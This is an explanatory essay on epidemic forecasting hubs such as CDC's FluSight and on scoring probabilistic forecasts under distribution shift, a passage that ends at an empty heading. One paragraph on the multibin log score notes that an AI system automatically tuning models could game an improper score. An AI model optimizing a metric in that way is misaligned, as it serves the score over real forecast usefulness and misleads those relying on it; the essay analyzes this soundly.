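# What epidemic forecasting hubs teach about evaluating AI predictions under distribution shift

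## What a forecasting hub is and what distribution shift means

An epidemic forecasting hub is a shared platform where many research teams submit predictions of the same quantities, in one format and by one deadline, before anyone knows the outcome. The organizers archive the submissions, combine them into a single forecast (the ensemble) and score everything once the outcomes are known. Health agencies in the United States and Europe use hubs to follow influenza, COVID-19 and other infections. Distribution shift is a change between the data used to build or test a system and the data it is later used on. The hubs have run through a pandemic, several new variants and repeated changes in the data, so their archives are a long record of prediction under such shift. People who evaluate AI models face the same problem, because a model that did well on last year's test data may do badly on this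 year's patients, and they can't tell from the old test score whether it will.

### One week at FluSight

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs a flu hub called FluSight. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026* defines the main target (the exact quantity to predict) as weekly hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza for each state, Washington DC, Puerto Rico and the whole country. The horizon, or how far ahead a prediction reaches, runs from the current week to three weeks later. Each Wednesday CDC releases admissions up to the previous Saturday, and teams have until 11 pm Eastern time that night to submit. CDC tied the deadline to the release, so every team can work from the same latest figures.

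On Wednesday 10 December 2025, the data ran through 6 December. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) reports that 30 groups submitted 38 eligible forecasts that week. The groups included university labs, California's health department, Los Alamos National Laboratory and a Google AI team. Each forecast consists of quantiles, values that the outcome should fall below with stated probabilities. One archived forecast, for Alabama in the week ending 14 October 2023, gives a 5% chance of fewer than about 6 admissions and a 15% chance of fewer than about 13. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles bound a 95% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with 95% probability. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside such intervals. A forecaster has good calibration when the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies.

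Archiving is probably the most important step in the process, because a team cannot improve its forecast after a dated copy is public. CDC's *COVID-19 Forecast Hub*, a sister hub to FluSight, automatically archives submissions that pass its format checks, and teams must name the people allowed to submit. FluSight's public archive holds more than ten million rows.

CDC then publishes the ensemble, which takes the median across the models that teams have put forward for it. On 10 December, the ensemble's likely range for the week ending 27 December was 5,400 to 26,800 admissions. Hospitals reported 33,301, about a quarter above the top of the range, according to CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* for that week. CDC had warned alongside the forecast that ensembles may not reliably predict rapid changes. One miss is weak evidence of bad calibration because even well-calibrated intervals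 sometimes miss, so judging the intervals requires forecasts from many weeks and places.

That is one reason full evaluations come late. The 2025–26 challenge closed on 20 May, and CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) appeared on 30 September. Hubs usually score forecasts with the weighted interval score (WIS), which adds the width of the prediction intervals to penalties for outcomes that fall outside them. Lower scores are better.

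### How the hubs came about

CDC launched its first flu challenge in 2013, inviting academic and industry researchers to forecast the timing, peak and intensity of the season (*Improving Researchers' Abilities to Forecast Epidemics*, Infection Control Today, 2019). It has held one every season since, except 2020–21, when there was little flu to forecast, according to CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the seasons up to 2019/20 separately from those from 2021/22 onward because the forecasting target changed. Teams first predicted influenza-like illness, meaning doctor visits for fever with a cough or sore throat, whatever the virus, and later predicted hospital admissions with confirmed flu. The analysis also used a different score for each period, so a model's results from the two periods are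 not directly comparable.

According to *Collaborative hubs* (Reich, Lessler and colleagues, 2022), other groups ran similar exercises for dengue and Ebola, and the COVID-19 hubs reused their networks, software and techniques. CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst opened the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer and colleagues (2022) counted four models forecasting deaths when their study period began that month and an average of 41 a week during the first ten months of 2021. *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022) lists several such collaborations, including a European COVID-19 Forecast Hub with its own ensemble. Modelers also set up scenario hubs, which collect projections of what would happen under stated assumptions about, for example, vaccination.

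The rapid growth in models brought confusion. *The Hubverse*, a conference talk, describes officials struggling to find anything reliable among inconsistent metrics and conflicting forecasts. The hubverse itself is a set of open-source tools and data standards for setting up a hub and for validating, combining and displaying forecasts. *Who we are*, by its developers, the Consortium of Infectious Disease Modeling Hubs, traces the work back to CDC's flu challenges. By March 2026 there were 31 hubs, including those for training and model development, according to *modelimportance* (2026). CDC's hubs for flu, COVID-19 and RSV (respiratory syncytial virus) have converged on one design, and the *RSV Forecast Hub* rules give the same quantile format, horizons and Wednesday deadline for all three. Newer hubs are more local. The *Flu MetroCast Hub* covers metropolitan areas, and its organizers score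 forecasts during the season and have committed to a pre-registered evaluation at the season's end, with the analysis specified in advance.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Write *x* for what a system sees, such as recent admissions or a photograph of a retina, and *y* for the outcome it predicts. A system trained on past data has learned from one joint distribution p(x, y), the frequency with which each input and outcome occur together. There are two ways to factor it:

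p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

A shift can enter through any of these factors. It can also enter through the way somebody records *y*, which the formula leaves out.

**Changed inputs.** Here p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a flu model takes the mix of circulating virus types as an input. In the last week of December 2025, 547 of the 600 influenza A viruses that US public health laboratories subtyped were H3N2. A model trained mostly on seasons with another mix would have had few examples of such inputs, even if everything it had learned about H3N2 was correct. An AI system that detects diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs can have the same problem. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) accepts the evidence that such a system works on the task its developers tested, but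 adds that differences in image quality and patient population still need to be checked at any clinic that plans to use it.

**The relation between inputs and outcome, p(y | x), can change**, so that the same recent curve leads to a different future. Cramer and colleagues say single models struggled to stay calibrated during the pandemic because policies and behavior kept changing. A new variant can also change this relation. Most of the H3N2 viruses that CDC characterized genetically in autumn 2025 belonged to a group called subclade K, and in laboratory tests antibodies raised against the vaccine's reference strain recognized only 3 of 59 H3N2 samples well. If existing immunity protects people less, a given number of admissions this week may be followed by more admissions next week than it would have been before. One week of data cannot establish whether subclade K caused the December miss.

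One AI example is a model that predicts how long a job applicant will stay with an employer. Mukundan and colleagues point out that retention reflects working conditions and outside opportunities as well as the person. When rival firms start hiring, people with the same résumés as before leave sooner. Monitoring the inputs would not reveal this change, because the résumés look the same. Only data on how long people stay can reveal it, and that takes months or years to collect.

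**Changed outcome frequency.** Here p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. ABC News' *Flu hospitalization rate at highest level for this time of year* (2026) reported in October that the US rate was the highest for that point in the calendar since the 2010 season, although still fairly low in absolute terms. A model that had learned to expect few flu hospitalizations in October would have given such a rate too little probability. In medical AI, a classifier might catch 90% of sick patients and wrongly flag 10% of healthy ones. Among 1,000 people of whom 100 are sick, it raises 90 true alarms and 90 false ones, so half of its alarms are correct. If the classifier and the disease stay the same but only 10 in 1,000 people are sick, as in a screening program, it raises 9 true alarms and 99 false ones, so only about one alarm in twelve is correct.

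**The way an outcome is measured can change** even if the outcome itself does not. A case count is the number of infections multiplied by the share that testing detects, so 1,000 infections at 20% detection and 400 at 50% both yield 200 cases. Mukundan and colleagues note that forecasters cannot distinguish such combinations using the counts alone. Reich and colleagues describe how shifting case definitions, testing rates and reporting schedules altered what a reported COVID-19 case represented during the pandemic. People skip routine appointments every Christmas, so the share of doctor visits due to flu-like illness can rise even if no more people are ill. CDC included this caution with its figure for late December 2025. CDC's published series of hospital admissions also has a gap from late April to the end of October 2024, because of a pause in mandatory reporting.

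AI evaluations often use human labels as their measuring instrument. Judgments of whether a comment is toxic vary with dialect and annotation practice, so a new team of annotators can change a model's measured accuracy even when the model and the comments stay the same.

The US SARS-CoV-2 Variant Nowcast Hub has had to build its whole scoring procedure around this problem. It collects estimates of each variant's share of infections, but the official family tree of variants keeps gaining branches. In April 2025, for example, scientists split one group, so viruses previously filed under one name now fell under two. According to *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues, 2026), the hub waits 90 days for late genetic sequences to come in, then classifies all the sequences by the tree as it stood when teams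 made their estimates, so teams are scored only on categories that existed at the time.

In practice the four kinds of shift overlap. A new variant may alter the course of an outbreak, raise the number of severe cases and prompt a change in testing in the same month. Distinguishing the shifts is still useful because they need different fixes. If only the frequency of the outcome has changed, adjusting the model's probabilities to the new rate may be enough. If the relation between the inputs and the outcome has changed, the model generally needs new outcome data to learn from. If the way the data are measured has changed, someone has to find out how they were produced.

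### Retrospective tests, revised data and the baseline

A retrospective test runs on past data after the outcomes are known. In a prospective test, forecasters record their predictions before the outcomes exist, and a forecasting hub collects such predictions on an ongoing basis. The obvious risk in a retrospective test is that the tester already knows the outcomes. A less obvious risk is that the input data may be better than what was available at the time.

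Hospitals report late and reclassify patients, so agencies keep correcting figures after publishing them. These corrections are called data revisions, and the version of the data available on a particular day is that day's vintage. In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) measured revisions to COVID-19 admissions in US states and territories during the 2024/25 season. In 40% of cases, the latest figure available to forecasters later changed by more than a tenth, and in 18% by more than a quarter. A retrospective test that uses the corrected series gives the model information that nobody had at the time, which is called information leakage. Genetic data can be even more misleading. On 19 February 2025, the variant then spreading across the US seemed to have jumped from under 25% of sequences to 50% within the latest week of data, but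 more complete data later showed a gradual rise.

Prospective forecasters have to anticipate how the data will be revised, and their scores depend partly on how well they do it. For its 2023–24 evaluation, CDC scored forecasts against data published on 3 May 2024, at the season's end, so a team working in December had to estimate the final figure from a provisional one.

Machine learning developers often split one dataset at random, train a model on one part and test it on the other. This offers less protection than it may seem to, because the test examples are new to the model but come from the same hospitals and years as the training examples. Mukundan and colleagues warn that such a split can preserve the same artifact in both parts, so that a model scores well by exploiting it.

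Scores also need to be compared with a baseline, because every model looks good in quiet weeks. Hubs use a persistence baseline, which forecasts that the latest observed value will continue, with a spread based on past noise. Relative WIS compares a model's WIS with the baseline's, adjusted for which forecasts the model submitted. A value below 1 means the model did better than the baseline.

US hospitals reported 17,955 flu admissions for the week ending 28 November 2026, according to Endemicity's *Influenza* (2026), a small site that republishes CDC's hospital data. Admissions had risen 75% in three weeks, so a persistence forecast made from the figure three weeks earlier would have centered on roughly 10,300, more than 40% too low. In a month when admissions are flat, the same forecast is hard to beat. It uses almost no information from earlier seasons, so distribution shift does little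 to make it less accurate. If a sophisticated model does worse than this forecast, the model's training may no longer be helping.

### Three things "evaluating AI under shift" can mean

The phrase covers questions that need different evidence.

One question about distribution shift is how well a fixed model performs on new data. For example, developers freeze a model that detects eye disease, and a hospital in another country tests it on its own patients and counts the errors. Hub archives inform this question mostly by analogy, because teams seldom freeze the models they enter. Cramer and colleagues note that some teams changed their models during the study, so a team's record reflects its people and the changes they made as well as any single version of the model.

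A hub can directly test how well an AI system forecasts new events. The system submits its forecasts by Wednesday night, like every other participant. Google has done this, and Bracher and Funk report that its system topped the leaderboards for all three diseases it forecast in the 2025/26 season. They also caution that relative performance can fluctuate markedly over time. Success at this task is also little evidence of how reliably the same system would read retinal photographs in a new clinic.

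The remaining question is how well anyone can predict a model's future error rate. Before the eye-disease detector goes into a new clinic, several teams might each submit quantiles for the share of cases it will miss there in its first six months, and a neutral party would archive the forecasts and later score them. The hub format would need little change, although forecasts of flu admissions are only indirect evidence of how accurate such predictions would be. The hub would also need an equivalent of the weekly hospital reports, so someone at the clinic would have to keep determining, by a fixed definition, which patients had the disease.

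## How probabilistic predictions are scored

After hospitals report, a hub scores each forecast by comparing its list of quantiles with one observed number, such as 33,301 admissions. Some scoring rules give forecasters a reason to submit something other than what they believe. Statisticians therefore first ask whether a rule is proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their real beliefs.

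### A yes/no example

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that flu admissions will rise next week. A simple rule would award the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so a report of 70% earns 0.7 if admissions rise and 0.3 if they don't. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* uses this rule, the linear score, as an example of one that looks sensible and is not proper. If the forecaster reports a probability r, the expected score is

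0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r

This keeps rising as r rises, so the best report is 100%. Honesty earns 0.58 on average and false certainty earns 0.70.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance and reports a probability r, the expected score is 0.7 ln r + 0.3 ln(1 − r), which is highest at r = 0.7. The honest report has an expected score of −0.61 (closer to zero is better), compared with −0.76 for a report of 90%. A report of 100% has an expected score of minus infinity, because it gives zero probability to an outcome the forecaster believes has a 30% chance. The log score is strictly proper, meaning that no other report has as good an expected score as the honest one.

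### FluSight's tolerance window

FluSight's early seasons used a variant of the log score. Teams spread their probability over bins, for example one bin for each 0.1 percentage point of doctor visits due to flu-like illness. The ordinary log score would have counted only the bin that contained the outcome y. CDC also counted the d bins on either side:

score = log[p(y − d) + … + p(y) + … + p(y + d)]

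For illness levels, d was five bins, or half a percentage point, and for the timing of the season's onset and peak, it was one week. There were reasonable motives for using this window. A forecast that misses the peak by a week is still useful to a health department, and the window made scores less sensitive to later corrections of the data.

*An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (Bracher, 2019) showed with small examples that the window also made the score improper. In one example, a forecaster gives the peak a one-in-three chance of falling in each of weeks 3, 4 and 5. The honest forecast has an expected score of −0.27, but claiming to be certain of week 4 scores 0, the highest possible, whichever of the three weeks turns out to be the peak. In another, the forecaster thinks week 2 is the most likely peak, at 60%, but gets the best expected score by putting about 91% on week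 3. The window in effect blurs each forecast over neighboring weeks before scoring it, so forecasters can improve their expected score by submitting something sharper than they believe, which the blurring then widens.

Bracher applied the trick to forecasts that Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted for the 2016/17 season. The altered forecasts scored better on all seven targets, and the average score for illness levels one week ahead rose from −0.30 to −0.19. But they were full of spikes and gaps, and no health official could have used them. Bracher strongly doubted that any team had gamed the score on purpose, but pointed out that a team could do so without noticing, by tuning a model to maximize the official score. The same can happen when an AI system writes the models and tunes them automatically. FluSight used the window until its 2018/19 edition.

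### Scores that use distance

The log score depends only on the probability given to what happened, so a near miss can score as badly as a wild one. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes distance into account:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

Here F(x) is the forecaster's probability that the outcome will be x or less, and 1(x ≥ y) is a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome y. The score measures how far apart the two curves are, and lower is better. If a forecaster puts all the probability on 100 and the outcome is 110, the curves differ by 1 between 100 and 110, so the CRPS is 10, the same as the absolute error. If the forecaster instead puts half the probability on 100 and half on 120, the curves differ by ½ between 100 and 120. Squaring that difference gives ¼, so the CRPS is ¼ × 20 = 5.

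The log score and distance-sensitive scores such as the CRPS disagree mostly when the outcome lands far out in the tails, as tends to happen after a shift. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, compare two forecasts of a quantity such as hospital beds needed. F has a mean of 60 and a wide spread, while G has a mean of 80 and is narrower. The outcome is 190. F gets the better log score (−9.37 against −9.69) because its longer tail made 190 slightly less implausible. G gets the better weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS (88.9 against 105.3, where lower is better, as given in the group's 2022 *Correction*). A hospital that had prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds under G and 118 under F, so G was arguably more useful even though both were badly wrong. Bracher and colleagues argue that distance-sensitive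 scores suit a pandemic, where such misses are common, but they concede that the log score may be the better choice if a single badly misguided forecast would do serious harm. The scores also disagreed about two models from the 2016/17 flu season. Their central predictions were fairly accurate and their CRPS was good, but their tails were too thin and their log scores were exceptionally poor.

### The interval score and the WIS

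Hubs collect quantiles, which are not enough to compute the log score or the CRPS exactly. The interval score needs only the two ends, l and u, of a prediction interval with coverage 1 − α, where α is 0.05 for a 95% interval and 0.5 for a 50% interval.

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) · max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) · max(y − u, 0)

The interval score adds the width of the interval, a penalty if the outcome falls below it (overprediction) and a penalty if the outcome falls above it (underprediction). An example shows why this score is proper. Raising the upper end of a 95% interval by one admission adds 1 to the width, but reduces the penalty by 2/0.05 = 40 whenever the outcome lies above the interval. These effects balance when the chance of that is 1 in 40, or 2.5%, which is where the upper end of a 95% interval should be.

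The WIS combines K such intervals with the error of the median m:

WIS = [½ · |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) · ISₖ] / (K + ½)

The COVID-19 hub used 23 quantiles, made up of the median and the endpoints of 11 intervals. The weight αₖ/2 cancels the factor 2/α in the penalties, so each admission between the outcome and the interval it falls outside adds one point to the score before the final division, for 50% and 95% intervals alike. Each admission of width adds a quarter of a point for a 50% interval and a fortieth of a point for a 95% interval.

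Suppose two forecasters both have a median of 100. A is cautious, with a 50% interval of 80–120 and a 95% interval of 50–160. B is confident, with corresponding intervals of 95–105 and 85–115. If the outcome is 110, A's median error contributes 5, its 50% interval contributes 40/4 = 10 and its 95% interval contributes 110/40 = 2.75. Dividing the total of 17.75 by 2.5 gives a WIS of 7.1. The table splits the scores into their parts, counting the median's error as overprediction or underprediction according to its direction.

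| Outcome | Forecaster | Width | Overprediction | Underprediction | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | A | 5.1 | 0 | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| 110 | B | 1.3 | 0 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| 200 | A | 5.1 | 0 | 68.0 | 73.1 |
| 200 | B | 1.3 | 0 | 92.0 | 93.3 |
| 60 | A | 5.1 | 16.0 | 0 | 21.1 |
| 60 | B | 1.3 | 32.0 | 0 | 33.3 |

If an outcome of 110 is a quiet week and 200 is a surge, B scores 1.8 points better than A in a quiet week and 20.2 points worse in a surge. B therefore has the better average score as long as surges make up less than 1.8/(1.8 + 20.2), or about 8%, of the weeks. In a 52-week test with four surges, B averages 12.1 and A averages 12.2, so B ranks first. With one more surge and the same forecasts, A ranks first, with an average of 13.4 to B's 13.8.

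This is consistent with propriety, which guarantees that no forecast can beat the true distribution on average. If 8% of weeks really are surges to 200, the right 97.5% quantile is 200, and a forecaster who knew that could beat both A and B. But propriety doesn't determine which of two imperfect forecasts is better. All forecasts are imperfect in practice, so the mix of conditions in the test can decide the ranking. That mix also helps explain why the persistence baseline can score well, as *Multi-model approach to understand and predict past and future dengue epidemic dynamics* notes for dengue.

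### Missing forecasts and relative WIS

Teams skip weeks, join late and leave out states, so their average scores cover different sets of forecasts. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) note in *The influence of ensemble size and composition* that WIS tends to be lower when there is little disease, so a model with forecasts mainly from calm periods gets a lower, and therefore better, average. Suppose a baseline scores 10 in a quiet week and 100 in a surge. Model X scores 8 and 80. Model Y scores 9 in the quiet week and submits nothing for the surge. The raw averages are 55 for the baseline, 44 for X and 9 for Y, so Y looks far better than X even though X scored better in the only week they both forecast.

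Relative WIS corrects for this by comparing models in pairs, using only the forecasts that both submitted:

θᵢⱼ = (mean WIS of model i) / (mean WIS of model j), over shared forecasts

The next step is to take the geometric mean of each model's ratios with all M models, including its ratio of 1 with itself, θᵢ = (θᵢ₁ · θᵢ₂ · … · θᵢM)^(1/M), and divide it by the baseline's θ. In the example, X gets 0.80 and Y gets 0.90, so X correctly ranks ahead of Y. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), which describes a widely used scoring package, recommends ranking models by this relative skill whenever forecasts are missing. The US evaluation of COVID-19 death forecasts, *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, used it to compare 28 models across 79 weeks and 55 locations.

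However, Y's 0.90 comes entirely from the quiet week, and the calculation in effect assumes that Y would have done about as well, relative to the others, in the surge. That assumption may be badly wrong. If forecaster B had skipped every surge, B's ratio to A would have been 5.3/7.1, or 0.75, even though B scores 28% worse than A in surges. A table of relative WIS should therefore also show the share of forecasts each team submitted, separately for calm and turbulent periods.

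Relative WIS also depends on the choice of baseline. Hubs use persistence, while *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting from wastewater data, uses a statistical time-series model called ARIMA. *EpiFlow* still calls WIS the field's de facto standard. A relative WIS of 0.9 is more impressive against a strong baseline than against a weak one. The same baseline can be strong when the epidemic curve is flat and weak when it is steep, so equal ratios from different periods needn't mean equally accurate forecasts.

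### Large states and the log scale

The weighted interval score (WIS) is in the same units as the quantity being predicted, so an average across states depends mostly on the large ones. Predicting 800 admissions when 1,000 occur is an error of 200, while predicting 5 when 10 occur is an error of only 5, even though it misses half of the admissions. Bracher and colleagues defend this weighting, arguing that predicting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than predicting 2 when 4 occur.

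Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, propose taking the logarithm of both the forecast and the outcome before computing the score, so that it measures relative error. The errors in the two states then become ln(1000/800) = 0.22 and ln(10/5) = 0.69, and the small state's forecast scores worse.

Epidemics tend to grow multiplicatively, which is another reason to score forecasts on the log scale. Suppose admissions start at 100 and multiply by 1.5 each week, reaching 225 after two weeks. One forecaster assumes a weekly factor of 1.25 and predicts about 156. Another assumes 1.8 and predicts 324. Both misjudge the weekly factor by the same ratio, 1.2, but their absolute errors are 69 and 99, so the forecaster who underestimated growth gets the better score. On the log scale, both errors are 2 × ln 1.2, or about 0.36. In general, the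 log error of a point forecast is the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the length of the forecast.

Bosse and colleagues compared ordinary and log-scale scores for seven models from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, covering 32 countries from March 2021 to December 2022. On the ordinary scale, the WIS of the hub's ensemble two weeks ahead rose almost in proportion to the predicted number of cases, by a factor of about 7.5 for every tenfold increase. On the log scale this dependence nearly vanished, with slightly higher scores where numbers were small. The models' average rankings changed considerably between the two scales, although the ensemble stayed first. Forecasts that kept rising after a peak dominated the ordinary scores. On the log scale they counted for less, and forecasts that missed a rise from low numbers counted for more. The log scores are probably more useful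 for early warning of a new wave, while a planner worried about running out of beds at the peak has reason to look at the ordinary ones.

The log scale can also make missed surges count for less, as it does for the two forecasters above. B now keeps the lead until surges make up about 12% of weeks, up from 8%, because both forecasts start from the same level and the logarithm compresses the large error at 200. The extra weight the log scale puts on missed upswings comes from comparing low-level weeks with high-level ones.

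The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every value before the transformation. The choice of that constant affects how much small places count. The score stays proper if the data are logged before scoring, but not if the logarithm is applied to a finished CRPS or WIS. In their simulated example, taking the logarithm of the score rewarded overconfident forecasts.

### Coverage by period

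WIS combines several qualities into one number, so hubs also report coverage, which is easier to interpret. Coverage alone shouldn't be used to rank forecasters, because a forecaster can reach 95% coverage by giving uselessly wide intervals most of the time and absurdly narrow ones the rest of the time. Bracher and colleagues compared two models for the 2016/17 flu season, and the one with the better WIS had 80% intervals that were too wide, since they contained every outcome.

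Average coverage can also hide the failures that matter most. In a year with 49 quiet weeks at 110 and three surge weeks at 200, forecasters A and B both have 95% intervals that contain the outcome in 49 of 52 weeks, or 94%, but in none of the surge weeks. An evaluator who published only the yearly figure would call both well calibrated, even though their forecasts would mislead a hospital in the worst three weeks of the year. The hubs' real-time forecasts have shown drops of this kind, so evaluators have to report coverage by period. *EpiFlow* reports it for each date, as the share of locations whose interval contained the actual value. Coverage on a single date is noisy evidence, because one national surge can push the outcomes in dozens of states outside their intervals at once.

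It is safer to define evaluation periods by something known when the forecasts were due, such as the dominant variant or the recent trend, than by what happened later. If an evaluator keeps only the weeks in which admissions turned out surprisingly high, even a perfect forecaster will have missed more than 5% of them, and someone who predicts a surge every week will score well. Bosse and colleagues also warn that rescaling forecasts by the value observed later can make a proper score improper. Results for weeks selected by their outcomes are still worth reporting as diagnostics, as long as nobody uses them to rank forecasters.

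### What a decision costs

A common objection to all of these scores is that they ignore what people do with a forecast. Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues (2026) prove a simple case in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation*. If the outcome follows a bell curve, two bell-curve forecasts that are equally wide and equally far off, one too high and the other too low, have the same expected WIS and the same expected log score. Yet being ten beds short may be much worse for a hospital than having ten spare beds.

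The objection is usually slightly overstated. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) notes that WIS can itself be derived from a decision problem. Suppose a manager must fix the number of beds in advance, and each missing bed costs 39 times as much as each unused one. The plan with the lowest expected cost is the 97.5% quantile, because 0.975/0.025 = 39. If the two errors cost the same, the best plan is the median. Each quantile is therefore the best plan for some ratio of costs, and WIS averages over a fixed set of these ratios. But that set was not chosen to match real health decisions. The usual weights are used because they make WIS approximate the CRPS.

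One proposed answer puts a limit on how much error can matter. The weighted contextual interval score, which Marshall, Parker and Gardner (2024), in *When are predictions useful?*, introduced, requires the user to state a threshold δ, the error beyond which a forecast is no use for the purpose at hand. The median and each interval then get a score between 0 and 1, and the final score is their plain average:

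median: min(|y − m|/δ, 1)  interval: min(α · IS/(2δ), 1)

Suppose a hospital can absorb an error of 50 beds. At an outcome of 110, A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.12; at 200, A scores 0.95 and B scores 1.00. Both forecasts are close to useless in the surge, so A's smaller error improves its score only slightly, and B now scores better overall until surges make up about 38% of weeks. Whether this ranking is appropriate depends on whether 50 beds is the right threshold.

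Marshall and colleagues applied the score to the US COVID-19 hub's ensemble forecasts of hospital admissions four weeks ahead, from May 2021 to May 2022. They set δ from the size of each state's past changes in bed capacity. The forecasts' usefulness fell substantially during surges and declines, and varied more over time than between states. The score isn't proper, so a forecaster could do better by reporting a forecast they don't believe. Marshall and colleagues recommend it only for retrospective evaluation.

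Gerlee and colleagues' own answer starts from a yes/no decision. Preparing for a severe flu season costs C. Failing to prepare for one that comes costs a larger amount L. Somebody who wants to minimize the expected expense should prepare whenever the probability of a severe season exceeds C/L. The value score compares three average expenses:

value score = (E_baseline − E_forecast) / (E_baseline − E_perfect)

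In the baseline, the decision-maker relies on the historical frequency of severe seasons, which was 32% in the study. With a perfect forecast, they would prepare only when necessary. A score of 1 means the forecast was as useful as a perfect one, and a negative score means the decision-maker would have done better using the historical frequency.

Gerlee and colleagues tested FluSight forecasts of whether the season's peak would exceed 6.6% of doctor visits. The model with the highest average value, 0.47, ranked second to last among the same models on FluSight's modified log score. The model with the best log score had an average value of −0.10. At C/L = 0.5, the high-value model matched a perfect forecast because it gave the one severe season a probability of 54.5% and every other season less than 50%. If it had given the severe season 49%, its value at C/L = 0.5 would have dropped from 1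 to 0. The study is good evidence that models can rank differently on value and accuracy, but it is weak evidence about which model to trust because it had only seven usable seasons, one of them severe.

Health departments seldom know C/L. *Probabilistic seasonal dengue forecasting in Vietnam* handled this problem by computing the value of its forecasts for a range of theoretical ratios. That approach seems sensible for a shared archive, since one set of quantiles can serve users with different costs. A hub can keep a proper score for the competition and let each user calculate value separately.

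### Past scores and future conditions

An average score estimates performance only under the conditions tested, so a forecaster who scored well last year may not score well next year. Using a proper scoring rule does not change this, nor does it ensure that the forecaster's beliefs are right.

When only the mix of conditions changes, an evaluator can partly correct for it by reweighting past scores. Suppose surges made up 4% of the test weeks, and B won with an average WIS of 8.8 against A's 9.7. If the evaluator has separate scores for quiet weeks and surges, and expects surges in 20% of the coming weeks, reweighting gives 22.9 for B and 20.3 for A, so the evaluator should switch to A. This works only if next year's surges resemble those in the archive. There are no past scores to reweight for a new variant that sends admissions to 400, or for a change in testing that changes what the reported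 numbers measure.

The archive may also hold less evidence than its size suggests, because fifty states in the same wave are not fifty independent tests. Bracher and colleagues note that the most common test for a difference in performance between two forecasters has no widely accepted extension to many linked places, so it is hard to tell how much of one forecaster's lead is luck.

Becker and colleagues tested whether recent scores are a useful guide to choosing models. Using European hub forecasts for five countries over 52 weeks, they picked the 3, 5, 8 or 10 models with the best scores in the previous four weeks and combined only those. Averaged over the countries, these combinations were about as accurate as combining every available model. Selecting models improved accuracy in some countries and reduced it in others, with no consistent pattern. A record longer than four weeks might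 work better in stable times, but it would also include scores from conditions that may no longer hold.

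## When combining predictions helps

A hub that can't tell in advance which model will do best can combine all the models' predictions. Suppose one team predicts 90 admissions, another predicts 120, and hospitals report 100. The average forecast, 105, is closer than either. If the teams had predicted 110 and 120, the average would have been 115, which is further off than the 110 forecast. The teams' errors are 10 and 20 in both cases, but the average beats both teams only when one forecast is too high and the other is too low.

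### Averaging quantiles or probabilities

Hubs combine whole distributions, and there are two common ways to average them. Quantile averaging takes a probability level, such as 97.5%, and averages the values that the teams gave for it. Probability averaging, also called the linear pool, takes a value, such as 125 admissions, and averages the teams' probabilities that the outcome will be no higher. With weights wᵢ that add up to 1, the formulas are:

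quantile average: Q(p) = Σ wᵢ · Qᵢ(p)
linear pool: F(x) = Σ wᵢ · Fᵢ(x)

*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference between averaging quantiles and linear pooling with two bell curves, one with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the other with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 5. Averaging their quantiles gives a bell curve with a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 7.5. The linear pool has the same mean but two humps. Its variance is the average of the two variances (62.5) plus the variance between the two means (100), so its standard deviation is 12.7. The 95% interval runs from about 95 to 125 for the quantile average and from about 84 to 128 for the pool. If the curves were forecasts of how many beds a hospital will need, a hospital with 125 beds would have a 2% chance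 of running out according to the quantile average and an 8% chance according to the pool.

Howerton and colleagues argue that the choice between averaging quantiles and pooling distributions should depend on why the models disagree. If the forecasts are noisy versions of one true distribution, averaging their quantiles reduces the noise. If each forecast describes a different possible future, pooling preserves the real uncertainty between them. Two teams that disagree about whether a new variant evades immunity are probably describing different futures. Averaging their quantiles would produce a fairly confident forecast halfway between theirs, which neither team believes.

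Pooling well-calibrated forecasts that differ from one another gives intervals that are too wide. If the individual forecasts are overconfident, though, the extra width can correct for this. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on archived FluSight forecasts from 42 models in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons.

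| Equal-weight method | WIS relative to baseline | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.73 | 57% | 96% |
| Median of quantiles | 0.80 | 48% | 81% |
| Mean of quantiles | 0.84 | 46% | 78% |

The pool did best largely because the 2022–23 peak was unusually large and came at an unusual time, and most models were overconfident about it. In the milder season before, the quantile methods were more reliable. Two seasons are too few to show which method is better in general, and a hub has to choose before it knows what the season will be like. Choosing the pool probably means slightly worse scores in calm periods and smaller losses in disrupted ones.

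### One wildly wrong forecast

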